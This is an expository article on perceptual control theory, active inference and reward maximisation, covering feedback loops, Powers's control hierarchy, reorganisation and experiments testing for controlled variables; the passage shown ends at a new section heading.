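# Perceptual control theory and active inference: how agents vary their means to hold a goal fixed

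## Fixed goals, varying means and the feedback loop

Perceptual control theory and active inference are theories of goal-directed behaviour, in which a person, animal or machine keeps changing what it does so that some result stays the same. For example, a driver in a crosswind constantly adjusts the wheel to keep the car in its lane. Perceptual control theory grew out of the engineering of feedback devices, while active inference grew out of statistical theories of the brain. A rival to both is the idea, familiar from economics and machine learning, that an agent does whatever it expects to bring the most reward.

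The standard illustration of such behaviour comes from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which compares Romeo with iron filings. When a magnet is brought near, the filings fly straight to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card for ever, although a short path round the edge would take them to the magnet. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". The same contrast holds under water. Air bubbles rising in a pail stay trapped beneath an upturned jar, whereas a frog in the same spot swims up, meets the glass, explores, goes back down and comes out under the rim.

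James's test for the presence of mind was the pursuit of a future end with a choice of means. Physiologists of the time were already using something similar. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. If they amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one. Some of them took the switch as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord, a conclusion James reported without endorsing. The test is still in use. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) builds a theory of cognition on the sentence "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", which it credits to James. That sentence does not appear in the chapter about Romeo, where the nearest phrase is "Again the fixed end, the varying means!"

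Romeo has not yet reached Juliet when he starts up the wall, so reaching her cannot be what causes him to climb. James's answer was that the *idea* of the end is already present and, together with the circumstances, determines what he does. This places the cause before the action but supplies no mechanism, and some of James's contemporaries doubted that there could be one. James cites the German philosopher Otto Liebmann, who argued that clockwork cannot notice that it is running slow and try to correct itself. That is true of clocks, but some other machines could already correct themselves. According to the *historical introduction* of a Cambridge textbook on control, Jean-Simon Bonnemain patented a self-correcting temperature controller in 1783 and used it to heat buildings.

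### Purpose without a future cause

The general explanation came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, started from voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the result but doesn't choose each muscle contraction. A torpedo that homes on its target also has a purpose, because reaching the target is part of how it works. A clock is orderly but doesn't move towards a final condition, and a gun serves its owner's purpose but has none of its own.

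The torpedo uses negative feedback. Signals from the goal return to the machine, and its behaviour at each moment depends on how far off target it is. The feedback is negative because it opposes the deviation; positive feedback would add to it. The torpedo steers by its present error, so the cause does not come after the effect. The three thought teleology, the explanation of behaviour by its purpose, had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to imply a cause later than its effect. They kept the idea of purpose without that implication. Gary Cziko's chapter *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains that the system already holds a specification of the goal, compares present conditions with it, and acts on the difference until the difference vanishes or becomes very small.

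Richard Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, objects that the 1943 paper treats goal-orientation as sufficient for purpose, even though James's iron filings look just as goal-oriented as Romeo until a card covers the magnet. The objection applies to the paper's broad definition of "purposeful", which covers any behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal. It has less force against the narrower definition of "teleological" behaviour, which requires the behaviour to be controlled by the error.

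In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated every stable system as goal-seeking in a simple sense, and saw no conflict between being wholly automatic and seeking a goal. If a pendulum is pushed to the right, for example, a force develops to the left, and vice versa. His more elaborate example is an anti-aircraft gun that uses radar echoes from the aeroplane and from its own bursting shells to bring the shells and the aeroplane together. Ashby held that nobody could tell this gun from one with a human crew by its behaviour alone.

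### Once round a thermostat's loop

*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, an engineering textbook chapter, uses the example of a house on a cold morning, when it is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 65°F. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity a system keeps near a chosen value by changing its own actions. The chosen value, 65°F, is the reference value (engineers also say "set point"). A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the reference value to find the difference, called the error. If the room is too cold, the thermostat opens the furnace's gas valve, heat enters faster than it leaks out, and the temperature rises. This changes the sensor's reading and shrinks the error, closing the feedback loop. The furnace shuts off a little above 65°F, the house cools, and the furnace lights again a little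 below 65°F.

A disturbance is any influence on the controlled variable other than the system's own action, such as heat leaking through the walls, wind, or a door left open. The thermostat senses only the temperature, which is enough for it to counteract all of these. Cziko makes the same point about a car's cruise control, which holds the speed against hills, headwinds, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug without distinguishing among them. An observer who knows the speed setting can predict when the car will arrive, but not how much fuel it will burn, because the cruise control varies the fuel to hold the speed.

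How well a loop holds its variable steady depends largely on loop gain, which is how strongly the system opposes an error after the effect has gone round the loop. In the textbook's example, a car with its throttle fixed for 65 miles an hour drops to 60 on a gentle slope. With feedback and a loop gain of 100, the same slope slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile an hour. Too much gain can make the system overshoot, correct too hard and overshoot again. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass to the mouth.

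A feedback loop must also counteract deviations from its goal. Ashby imagines a thermostat set to 37°C after something has raised the temperature to 40°C. A working thermostat brings the temperature back down and keeps it within limits that can be specified. If one component is reversed, the thermostat heats when it should cool, and the temperature can rise until the solder melts.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same case to distinguish agents from other systems. It defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects on the world. If a heater were altered so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent under this definition. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because designers who knew of the change would have built the thermostat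 differently.

Marken treats Romeo as a control system whose controlled variable is his distance from Juliet, with walls and hostile relatives as disturbances. This explains how he corrects for whatever pushes him off course, but does not by itself explain how he gets past the wall. A loop that only reduced the distance would hold him against the bricks whenever the way to the gate led away from Juliet. James's frog likewise has to swim *down*, away from the air, before it can escape. A single loop, such as a thermostat, varies only how much it does. To do something different, the system needs an addition, which might be a higher loop that resets the lower one's reference value, a plan, a habit from earlier trials, or blind trial and error.

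### Other ways to perturb an agent

It helps to have a wider word than "disturbance" for cases like the wall. A perturbation is any change that comes to an agent from outside, including a disturbance, a blocked route, a faulty sensor or a changed goal. A system that copes with one of these may fail completely with another. If the thermostat is in a living room with a fire burning, its reading stays at the set temperature while the study goes cold. But if someone turns the dial from 55°F to 65°F, the thermostat maintains the new temperature as readily as it did the old one.

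Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay from the literature on AI alignment, sorts systems by the perturbations they can absorb. A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. A capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over the barrier. The ball and the robot differ as James's filings and Romeo do, but Flint treats the difference as a matter of degree. Flint also adds a property that James did not consider. A tiny change to the robot's memory can give it a different destination for the ball, whereas no tiny change will make a ball on its own roll somewhere else. The robot's goal is a separate part that someone can rewrite, which is convenient for its owner but also a weakness. A self-driving car, for example, may recover from being shoved across the road but not from a few altered bits in its computer.

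### States, observations, policies and rewards

The terms "hidden state" and "observation" come from statistics and machine learning. A hidden state is a condition of the world that an agent cannot measure directly, such as the temperature of the whole house. An observation is what its sensors measure, such as the temperature at one spot on the living-room wall.

A policy is a rule or plan for choosing an action in each situation. A thermostat has about the simplest policy possible, which is to heat when the reading is low and stop when it is high. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses the thermostat to illustrate a policy with no memory. Reward is a number attached to states or outcomes, and designers build or train an agent to maximize the expected total reward.

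Kenton and his co-authors give an example with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so one time in four it slides the wrong way. The cheese lies on the right nine times in ten. Finding it is worth 1 and missing it 0. Going right wins the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the best policy is to go right. If the cheese moves so that it usually lies on the left, and the mouse learns of this, the best means of getting the same reward is to go left.

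But the mouse has to learn of the change. Most policies from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on reward, do not change once training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

### Three accounts and where they part

Perceptual control theory, which the engineer William T. Powers developed from the 1950s onwards, holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions at reference values that arise inside them, through feedback loops like a thermostat's. The neuroscientist Karl Friston did most to create active inference. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of how the world and its own actions produce its observations. The model treats the observations the agent prefers as the ones to expect, and the agent acts to bring them about. On the reward-maximising account,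 an agent varies its means because the policy with the highest expected total reward specifies different actions in different circumstances.

All three often lead to the same behaviour, such as the driver steering into the wind. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes active inference as working without explicit rewards, yet reports that it often performs about as well as classical reinforcement learning on that field's benchmarks. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) favours active inference but acknowledges that reward-based methods can also represent uncertainty and explore. It claims that they often need extra components to do so, whereas active inference uses a single objective.

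They differ more sharply over what the agent holds fixed, which is a perception in perceptual control theory and a preferred pattern of observations in active inference. A reward-maximiser need not hold anything fixed, unless its reward happens to be greatest at some particular value. An agent can keep an observation where it wants it without controlling the underlying state. In a story from the control textbook, a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory, told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees, held the thermometer under the cold tap. The reading was fine, but the batch was dangerously hot and exploded. Watching behaviour also does not always reveal which quantity is the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis player who may be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin; many matches would look the same either way.

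An agent blocked by a wall has to find new means to its goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the ability to combine goals with knowledge of the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. In its example, a rat knows how to reach a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and also by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes does not give a sensible route that collects all three. The rat has to combine the goals and work out new behaviour, which it cannot do by drawing on a store of ready-made responses.

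Working something out afresh seems to require a model of the world, but how much of one is an open question. The thermostat controls temperature without forecasting anything. The control textbook compares simple feedback to driving in thick fog, when only the nearest strip of road is visible, and notes that engineers use advance information wherever they can get it. For example, a power station can raise steam before the evening demand arrives. A cat does something similar when it runs to where the mouse is going to be.

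The accounts also differ on when an agent stops. A control system has nothing left to correct once the error is gone, though it keeps sensing and will act again when a disturbance brings the error back. Whether a reward-maximiser stops depends on the reward, since it has a reason to continue if the total can always grow. An active-inference agent may keep acting even when it already has the observations it prefers, if there is something worth finding out.

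## Perceptual control theory: behaviour keeps a perception at its reference value

A thermostat's owner sets its reference temperature. A driver also needs a reference position in the lane to correct towards, but no one else sets it. Powers, who had learned to repair gun-pointing control systems during the Second World War, concluded that organisms set their own reference values. He began developing the idea with the physicist R. K. Clark in 1953, and the clinical psychologist R. L. McFarland soon joined them. The three published it in two papers in 1960, and Powers expanded it in his 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*.

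The theory's central claim is that organisms control what they sense, not what they do. Powers applies this to driving in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of papers from 1960 to 1988. A driver who held the steering wheel at a fixed angle would soon leave the road. Drivers instead keep the view through the windscreen constant, moving the wheel as much as that requires.

"Perception" here means any signal in the nervous system that stands for some feature of the world or the body, whether or not the person is conscious of it. Examples include signals that stand for the strain in a tendon or a person's status among colleagues.

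The reference value is a physical signal too. Powers describes a worker who has to keep a steam gauge at 327 pounds per square inch, turning the valve one way at 328 and the other way at 326. The dial shows only the current pressure, so the worker has to remember the target. Engineers who wanted to automate the job made the target a voltage inside the machine. An operator can change that voltage with a knob, whereas processes inside an organism set its reference values. Other people can ask a driver to change lanes, but they cannot directly reset the driver's reference value.

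### Four blunders

Powers expected psychologists to welcome the theory, but for decades most of them ignored it. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) attributed this to four "blunders" in how psychologists had adopted cybernetics.

Some people dismissed control theory as an analogy between people and machines. Powers replied that engineers had modelled the machines on people. Before engineers in the 1930s could build a device to hold a meter at a chosen reading, they had to work out what a person did when doing that job.

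Another mistake was to describe behaviour by the effects that interest the observer. A control system can be organised only around effects that its own sensors detect, so its other effects are side effects, even if they matter to someone else.

Powers traced a third blunder to a diagram in Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) that shows an arrow labelled "input" entering the point where subtraction takes place. Psychologists took this input for a sensory stimulus, but it is the reference value, which engineers draw as coming from outside because a user sets it. Under this misreading, the organism has no purpose of its own and only responds to stimuli.

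The last blunder came from studying people as parts of machines, such as pilots and gunners. An experimenter would tell someone to keep a pointer on a mark, and then call any distance between them an "error". But a pilot can hold the artificial horizon above its mark on purpose while losing altitude. The distance is an error only for someone who has adopted the mark as a reference value. Experimenters got people to adopt this reference value and then left it out of the analysis, which hid the fact that people can choose a different one.

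This history comes from a partisan, and a theory that has been misread can still be wrong. But the dispute about Wiener's arrow has calculable consequences.

### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose that it is 0°C outside and a heater has to keep a room at 20°C. Let *p* be the perceived temperature, *r* the reference value, *o* the warmth that the heater adds and *d* the warmth that a disturbance, such as sunshine, adds. Let *G* be the loop gain. The room's temperature is the sum of the two sources of warmth, and the heater's output is proportional to the error:

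p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

Putting the second equation into the first gives p = Gr − Gp + d. Collecting the terms in *p* on one side then gives

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

and, since o = p − d,

o = G(r − d) / (1 + G).

A gain of 30 is realistic for a person, since Powers estimated at least 30 from practised volunteers steadying a marker on a screen. The table compares gains of 1 and 30 when the sun comes out and adds 10 degrees.

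| Loop gain | Disturbance | Perception | Error | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 19.35 | 0.65 | 19.35 |
| 30 | 10 | 19.68 | 0.32 | 9.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

With a gain of 30, sunshine that would otherwise warm the room by ten degrees warms it by only about a third of a degree, because the heater reduces its own warming by almost ten degrees. In general, a fraction 1/(1 + G) of the disturbance remains, where G is the gain, which is 1/31 here. With a gain of 1, half of the disturbance remains, and the room is far too cold even before the sun comes out.

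Some error always remains in this kind of loop, because the error drives the heater. Making the heater twice as sensitive, by doubling the gain to 60, roughly halves the error in the sunless room, from 0.65 to 0.33, but raises the output only slightly, from 19.35 to 19.67.

If the sun stays out and someone raises the reference value to 25, the perception rises to 24.52. The loop that resisted ten degrees of warming from the sun follows a five-degree change in its reference value almost exactly. Powers had seen this contrast in naval guns. The barrel of a power-controlled gun feels set in concrete to anyone who leans on it, though only a motor holds it up. But the gunner can swing it about by turning a knob between two fingers.

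The equations also show how an observer can mistake a disturbance for a stimulus. When the gain is high, the output is very nearly r − d, so it mirrors the disturbance. Powers gives the example of a bird that has eyes fixed in its head and turns its head to follow a bug. If the bird tracks perfectly, the bug's image doesn't move on the retina, so there is no changing stimulus there to produce the turning. But the head's angle matches the bug's so precisely that the turning looks like a response to the bug. This match comes from the geometry of vision and would look much the same in birds with different nervous systems, provided that they kept the image still.

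Powers applied the same arithmetic to a rat that presses a lever for food. Suppose the rat keeps its food supply at two pellets a minute. If each pellet requires ten presses, the rat presses 20 times a minute, and if the requirement rises to twenty presses, it presses 40 times. If the experimenter then adds one free pellet a minute, pressing falls to 20, and with two free pellets it stops. Powers cited experiments in which animals do work faster as the requirement rises and stop when they get enough free food. He also noted that on very demanding schedules the effort itself would become a disturbance. The pattern fits a controlled rate of feeding, but an animal that maximised reward might also slow down when given free food, if each extra pellet was worth less to it than the one before.

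### Why delay limits gain

The equations so far treat everything in the loop as happening at once, but signals take time to go round, and with a delay a high gain can make the loop unstable. Suppose the heater works in steps, with the room at 0°C, no sun and a gain of 30. The error is 20, so the heater adds 600 degrees. The error is now −580, so at the next step the heater takes away 17,400. Each correction is thirty times the size of the error, so it overshoots and leaves a bigger one. A loop that works like this settles down only if its gain is below 1, which is too weak to control much.

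The remedy is to slow the output down. At each step, let it move only a fraction *K* of the way from its present value to the newly calculated one:

new o = o + K[G(r − p) − o]

Each step then multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − K(1 + G). With G = 30 and K = 1/31, that factor is zero, so the heater's output goes from 0 to the correct value, 19.35, in one step. If K is smaller, the output approaches that value gradually. If K is larger but still below 2/31, the output overshoots by less each time. At K = 2/31 it swings between 0 and 38.71 forever, and above 2/31 the swings grow.

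Slowing part of a feedback loop lets it stay stable at much higher gain, which makes the whole system faster and more precise than one without feedback. Powers worked this out in reply to psychologists who analysed behaviour as an alternating chain of stimuli and responses. Anyone who leaves out the slowing will conclude that strong feedback is impossible. Powers recalled a well-known cyberneticist who claimed this decades after the engineer H. S. Black had found out, in the 1920s, how to keep amplifiers with very high loop gains stable.

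### A hierarchy of reference values

The fastest loops that produce human movement run through the spinal cord. By Powers's count there are 600 to 800 of them, each controlling the sensed strain in one tendon, over a range from about a tenth of a gram to more than 300 kilograms. The brain can move an arm by changing the reference values of these loops, as the gunner does with the knob. If it simply added its own pull to the muscle, the loops would cancel that pull as a disturbance, just as they resist when someone pushes the arm.

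Powers applied this principle to the whole nervous system, which he described as a hierarchy. Each higher level combines signals from the level below into its own perception and acts only by setting reference values for that level, so only the lowest level produces movement directly.

In *Mind Readings*, Marken gives the example of people getting to the shop by driving a car, which they do by turning a wheel, which they do by tensing muscles. Suppose a gust pushes the car to the left. The loop that controls the car's position in the lane now has an error, so it outputs a new reference value for the wheel's angle, a few degrees to the right. The wheel loop compares this value with the angle the driver sees and feels, and resets the reference values for strain in the arm tendons. The muscle loops contract the muscles until the strain matches those values. The wheel turns, the car moves back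 and the error in its position shrinks.

Each loop corrects for its own disturbances. If the steering is stiff, the wheel loop sets a higher reference for muscle strain, and if a muscle is tiring, the muscle loop drives it harder. The lane loop needs no information about the stiffness or the fatigue.

If a lorry has broken down ahead, a higher system that controls progress towards the shop can set the lane loop's reference value to the middle of the next lane. Nothing below has to change, and the loops that had been keeping the car out of the next lane now steer it there. This resetting of goals from above is the theory's first source of new means. A single loop could not get Romeo around the wall, but a higher system can, by making "away from Juliet" the lower system's goal for a while. The 1960 papers mention an animal that switches from fighting to fleeing when its opponent proves too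 strong.

However, the hierarchy produces the detour only if the higher system controls something that the detour improves, such as progress along a route. If Romeo perceived only his distance from Juliet at every level, he would stay against the wall. The hierarchy can include a perception of a route, but its general design does not guarantee that Romeo has one.

The 1960 papers describe a two-person demonstration of the levels of control. One person holds out an arm, and the other gives it a sudden push downwards. The arm springs back. Next, the first person agrees to swing the arm down as fast as possible on feeling the push. The arm still springs up before going down, and the person cannot suppress this rebound. In the third stage, the first person has to swing the arm sideways to the other person's fingertip, which moves a few inches at the moment of the push. The arm rebounds, swings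 to where the finger was, and then corrects more slowly to where it is now. An even slower response appears when one person tracks the other's finger round a circle. When the finger stops dead, the follower carries on round for nearly half a second, and practice hardly shortens this.

One would expect these delays if slower loops set the reference values of faster ones, but they are weaker evidence for any exact list of levels. Marken and Powers later acknowledged how difficult it is to show that a single-level model of equal complexity could not produce the same behaviour.

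Many higher systems share the same muscles, so the reference value for each muscle loop is a weighted sum of their outputs. The systems need not interfere with each other as long as their perceptions can vary independently, but two systems with incompatible reference values for the same variable will conflict.

### Reorganisation: new control systems by trial and error

Suppose a mechanic has crossed the steering, so that turning the wheel right sends the car left. Each correction now makes the error worse, as with Ashby's reversed thermostat. Changing the reference value cannot fix this, because the lane loop's output acts in the wrong direction. The 1960 papers acknowledge that a finished hierarchy can cope with new arrangements of the world but not with a change in how the world responds to action. Coping with such a change requires the control systems themselves to change.

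Powers called this process reorganisation, and it is the theory's second source of new means. It depends on what he called intrinsic variables, bodily states such as those behind hunger, whose reference values the organism inherits. When one of these variables departs from its reference value, connections in the brain begin to change at random, and the larger the departure, the faster they change. Eventually a new arrangement produces behaviour that happens to return the variable to its reference value. The changes then die away, and that arrangement stays.

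The process does not identify which connection was at fault. Powers (2003), in *E-coli reorganization principle*, argues that it has to work without this information. It must be simple enough to inherit, and it cannot depend on skills or knowledge that come later because it has to work in a newborn, perhaps even before birth.

Powers contrasted reorganisation with reinforcement, the theory that a reward makes the behaviour that produced it more likely. In reorganisation, a lack starts change and the end of the lack stops it. Powers thought this explained why water will not train an animal that is hungry but not thirsty. Reinforcement theorists can explain this too, contrary to what he thought, but they have to add that deprivation alters how rewarding a thing is. In Powers's theory, the result follows from how learning starts.

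Random changes can still produce directed behaviour. Powers's example was the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which finds food without being able to steer. It swims in a straight line by spinning its seven or eight flagella, the whip-like filaments on its body. From time to time some of them reverse and the bacterium tumbles, then sets off in a direction unrelated to the last one. It senses whether the concentration of a nutrient is rising or falling as it swims, and tumbles sooner when it is falling and later when it is rising.

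Suppose that half of the bacterium's new directions lead straight towards the food and half lead straight away from it, and that it swims for two seconds when heading towards the food but only one when heading away. On average, in every three seconds it gains two seconds' worth of distance and loses one, so it approaches the food at a third of its swimming speed without ever choosing a direction.

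Marken and Powers (1989) modelled this as a control process, in which the system keeps the favourable results of random actions and quickly abandons the unfavourable ones. They argued that the system's own organisation does the selecting, whereas in reinforcement or natural selection the environment does. People can also control a result this way. In an experiment Marken published in 1985, volunteers kept a moving cursor near a target, although they could only press a bar that sent it off in a random direction. With a similar program, in which the user taps the space bar, Powers found that people reach the target on average at least half as fast as if they could steer.

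The same method becomes a theory of learning if the connection strengths in a control system take the place of the bacterium's position. The strengths all drift together in a random direction. They keep drifting that way while the intrinsic error is falling, and when it rises the system "tumbles" and they drift in a new random direction. This improves on the 1960 version, which shuffled connections with no such timing. Powers later admitted that version had seemed about as inefficient as a process could be.

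Speed is still a problem. Powers tried the method on sets of simultaneous equations and reported that it slowed down as he added variables but was "still respectably fast" with as many as 50, though a nervous system has vastly more. In a space of *n* dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√n of its length along the best one, which is 14% for 50 connections and 0.1% for a million. Powers also wrote that the method was sure to reach the best possible solution eventually, but added almost immediately that it wouldn't work under all conditions. The caution is warranted, because a search that turns back whenever things get worse can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Reorganisation looks most plausible where it has only a few connections to adjust and the existing hierarchy does the rest.

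The direct evidence from human learning is slight. In an experiment still under way in 1960, Powers and his colleagues gave people a task with five orders of skill to learn one after another. Just before reaction times dropped to a new plateau, they regularly became longer and more erratic. This would be expected if old control systems were breaking down as new ones formed, but also if people were trying out a different strategy.

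### Where perceptions and plans come from

Critics can fairly say that the theory relies mostly on perceptions but explains little about how they arise. A driver can control progress towards the shop only if something in the brain computes that progress. The 1960 papers do not specify the form of such computations. In them, Powers and his co-authors propose six orders of perception, but admit that they cannot say why there should be these six, which might even be peculiar to their own culture. By 1988 Powers had eleven, from the intensity of a sensation up through relationships, sequences and principles to whole systems such as a self or a science.

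Powers's first reply was that reorganisation alters the parts of the brain that form perceptions as well as the parts that act, so new perceptions arise in the same way as new skills. On this account, a person who suddenly sees a pattern in familiar material is experiencing such a change. His second reply was that an experimenter can find out whether someone is controlling a perception without knowing how it arises. The first reply is open to all the doubts about the speed of reorganisation. The second is stronger, because an experimenter can use it without waiting for a theory of the brain.

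The theory gives planning a more specific mechanism, which the 1960 papers call the imagination connection. Normally a higher system sends down a reference value, the lower system acts until its perception matches, and that perception goes back up. In imagination, the reference value goes straight back up in place of the perception. Without any muscle moving, the higher system then receives the signal it would have received if the lower system had matched its perception to the reference. For example, a golfer might think of using the putter like a billiard cue, imagine it briefly, realise that this isn't golf, and drop the idea without trying it.

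This works for the golfer because the idea clashes with another of the golfer's goals, but it would not help Romeo with a locked gate. In the imagination connection, every goal that a higher system sets appears to be met at once, so if Romeo imagined going through the gate, he would simply imagine himself on the other side. To discover the lock without walking to the gate, he would need a representation of how gates respond to being pushed.

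Powers was sceptical of calculating actions in advance. He argued that a system would need to know the physics linking its actions to the controlled variable, and which disturbances would be acting by the time it moved, to work out the right output. He allowed that advance information might occasionally help, but only as a supplement to feedback. In 1988 he wrote that all knowledge consists of models of the world, but he claimed that a driver in a crosswind doesn't need to consult one.

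## How experiments identify what an organism is controlling

Experimenters identify which perception someone is controlling with the test for the controlled variable, in which they disturb a quantity and check whether the person's actions cancel the effect. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, gives the example of a fugitive who keeps seeing the same car in the rear-view mirror. The other driver may be tailing the fugitive or just going the same way. Watching for longer won't show which, but making a few random turns probably will. If the car is still there afterwards, its driver is almost certainly controlling the distance between the two cars.

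### The test, step by step

The experimenter first guesses, as exactly as possible, which variable the organism is controlling. They calculate how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, then apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable moves. If it moves about as far as expected, the guess was wrong and they try another. Researchers have tested several guesses this way to explain how fielders catch fly balls. If the variable moves much less than expected, something is opposing the disturbance.

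Something other than a control system can hold a variable still despite a disturbance. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points out that a nail does this. The experimenter therefore has to find an action that changes along with the disturbance and cancels its effect.

The last step is to block the organism's perception of the variable. Control should then fail, because an organism cannot control what it cannot sense. If a driver stayed in lane after someone painted out the left-hand line, the driver would have to be steering by something else, such as the right-hand kerb.

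The disturbance must also be one the system can counteract. A hurricane could blow a car off the road whatever the driver was controlling.

A recent experiment with honey-bees shows why the last step matters. Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025), in *Living Control Systems: Exploring a Teleonomic Account of Behavior in Apis mellifera*, trained 14 bees to feed from sugar solution on an orange dot, then turned on a fan 20 centimetres away. Thirteen of the bees landed on every trial, whether the wind came from the front, the left or the right. They tried various approaches and came to favour flying straight into the wind. The bees were clearly working against the disturbance, but what they were controlling is less clear. The researchers took it to be the distance to the food, but they didn't block any of the bees' senses, so the result fits just as well if the bees were controlling something else,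 such as the image of the dot.

### Powers's six experiments

Powers ran the full test in the 1978 paper, using volunteers who had practised the task. Each volunteer sat at a screen and held a control stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down over a grid of fixed dots. Sixty times a second, the computer set the cursor's position by adding the stick's position to a smoothly changing random number. That number was the disturbance, and the volunteers could sense it only through the cursor. A typical run lasted 60 seconds. Each run used a different disturbance because a critic had suggested that people were memorising the regular waves Powers used at first.

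In the first experiment, people had to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots. The cursor strayed by only about 2% of full scale, and the handle's movements were a mirror image of the hidden disturbance. In the second, people chose a different position for the cursor and held it there just as well. The apparatus had not changed, so the new reference value must have come from the people themselves.

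In the third experiment, the person had to move the cursor in a slow rhythm. With the disturbance off, the handle moved in the same rhythm as the cursor. When the disturbance was on, the handle moved irregularly but the cursor kept its rhythm. Anyone who recorded only the person's hand would have missed the pattern the person was producing. Powers judged the match by eye and admitted that this was not adequate for serious work.

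The fourth experiment changed how the handle worked, and its results need a section of their own. In the fifth, the screen showed four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved cursors 1 and 3 one way and cursors 2 and 4 the other. Each volunteer picked one cursor to hold steady, but since the handle moved all four, its movements did not make the choice obvious. To identify the chosen cursor, Powers calculated a stability factor for each one:

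S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

Here V_obs is the observed variance of the cursor's position. V_exp is the variance it would have had if the handle and the disturbance had moved independently, which is the sum of the variances each would cause alone. Suppose either one alone would give the cursor a standard deviation of 10 units, and so a variance of 100, making V_exp 200. If the cursor's actual standard deviation is only 2, V_obs is 4 and S is about −6.

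An S of zero means the person is not controlling the cursor, and a positive value means the person's actions are making it less steady. For the chosen cursor, S typically fell between −4 and −9. For the others, it lay between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, control failed, but covering the other three made no difference.

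In the sixth experiment, people had to hold steady some aspect of the display *other* than the position of a single cursor. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. They eventually found they could keep cursors 1 and 4 level with each other while both moved up and down, keep three cursors in a straight line, or hold the angle between three cursors constant. Including the positions of the four single cursors, Powers counted at least 16 aspects that a person could control with the handle, though only one at a time. The screen and the handle were the same in every case, so which aspect stayed steady depended only on the person.

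### The behavioural illusion

In the fourth experiment, a handle at position *x* moved the cursor by Ax + Bx³, so it had a disproportionate effect towards the ends of its range. If A is 1 and B is 2, for example, the person must hold the handle at −0.5 to cancel a disturbance of 0.75, and at −1 to cancel a disturbance of 3. The second disturbance is four times as large, but the handle has to move only twice as far.

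The relation between the disturbance and the handle movement comes from the handle. It is the inverse of the feedback function, the rule by which a system's output affects the variable it controls. A psychologist who treated the disturbance as a stimulus and the handle movement as a response might mistake this relation for a law of human behaviour, and conclude that people become less sensitive as stimuli get stronger. Powers called this mistake the behavioural illusion. An observer could make the same mistake about the bird that turns its head to follow a bug.

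The volunteers' results fell close to the inverse curve, the cursor still strayed by only about 2%, and most people didn't notice that anything had changed. In a more extreme version, the handle moved the cursor the wrong way near the centre of its range. A few people complained that it was broken, but they learned to skip quickly over the faulty region and followed the predicted curve on either side of it.

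The illusion depends on good control. When someone tracks badly, their movements depart from the inverse curve, and those departures carry information about the person. The experiment also doesn't show that psychology's other laws are illusions. To show that, researchers would have to establish for each law that the stimulus disturbs something the participants are controlling.

### How a cause can leave no correlation

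In these experiments, the correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above .99, ignoring the sign, while the correlation between handle and controlled cursor was normally below .1. This seems backwards, since people could react to the disturbance only through the cursor. A researcher who chose variables by their correlations with the handle would discard the cursor people were watching and keep the disturbance, which they couldn't see.

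The simple loop equations do not predict this. In them, the output is the gain times the error, so if the reference value is constant, the output and the perception have a correlation of −1. Kennaway shows what can disrupt this correlation.

One possibility is an integrating output, in which the error determines how fast the output changes rather than how large it is. In such a heater, the flame grows quickly if the room is very cold, grows slowly if it is nearly warm enough, and stays as it is once the temperature is right. The error therefore correlates with the flame's rate of change rather than with its size, because over a long period a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change. A child's swing, for example, passes each point of its arc as often going forwards as going backwards, so its direction can't be worked out from its position.

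Kennaway simulated such a system for 1,000 seconds with a randomly varying disturbance. The output correlated .002 with the perception and −.999 with the disturbance. Powers had already noticed that the volunteers' data suggested an output of roughly this kind.

Noise can also hide the link. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the perception exactly equals the output plus the disturbance, but the experimenter can measure only 90% of the variation in the disturbance. The output plus the measured disturbance has a correlation of only .13 with the perception, because the system controls the perception so well that the unmeasured part of the disturbance varies several times more than the perception does. Similarly, a little random variation in a person's hand or eye could swamp the tiny movements of a well-controlled cursor.

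A control system's response to a disturbance can badly mislead a researcher who doesn't know the system is there. For instance, a candle near a thermostat makes the furnace burn less. A researcher who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might look for the part of the furnace that detects candles.

### Predicting individual people

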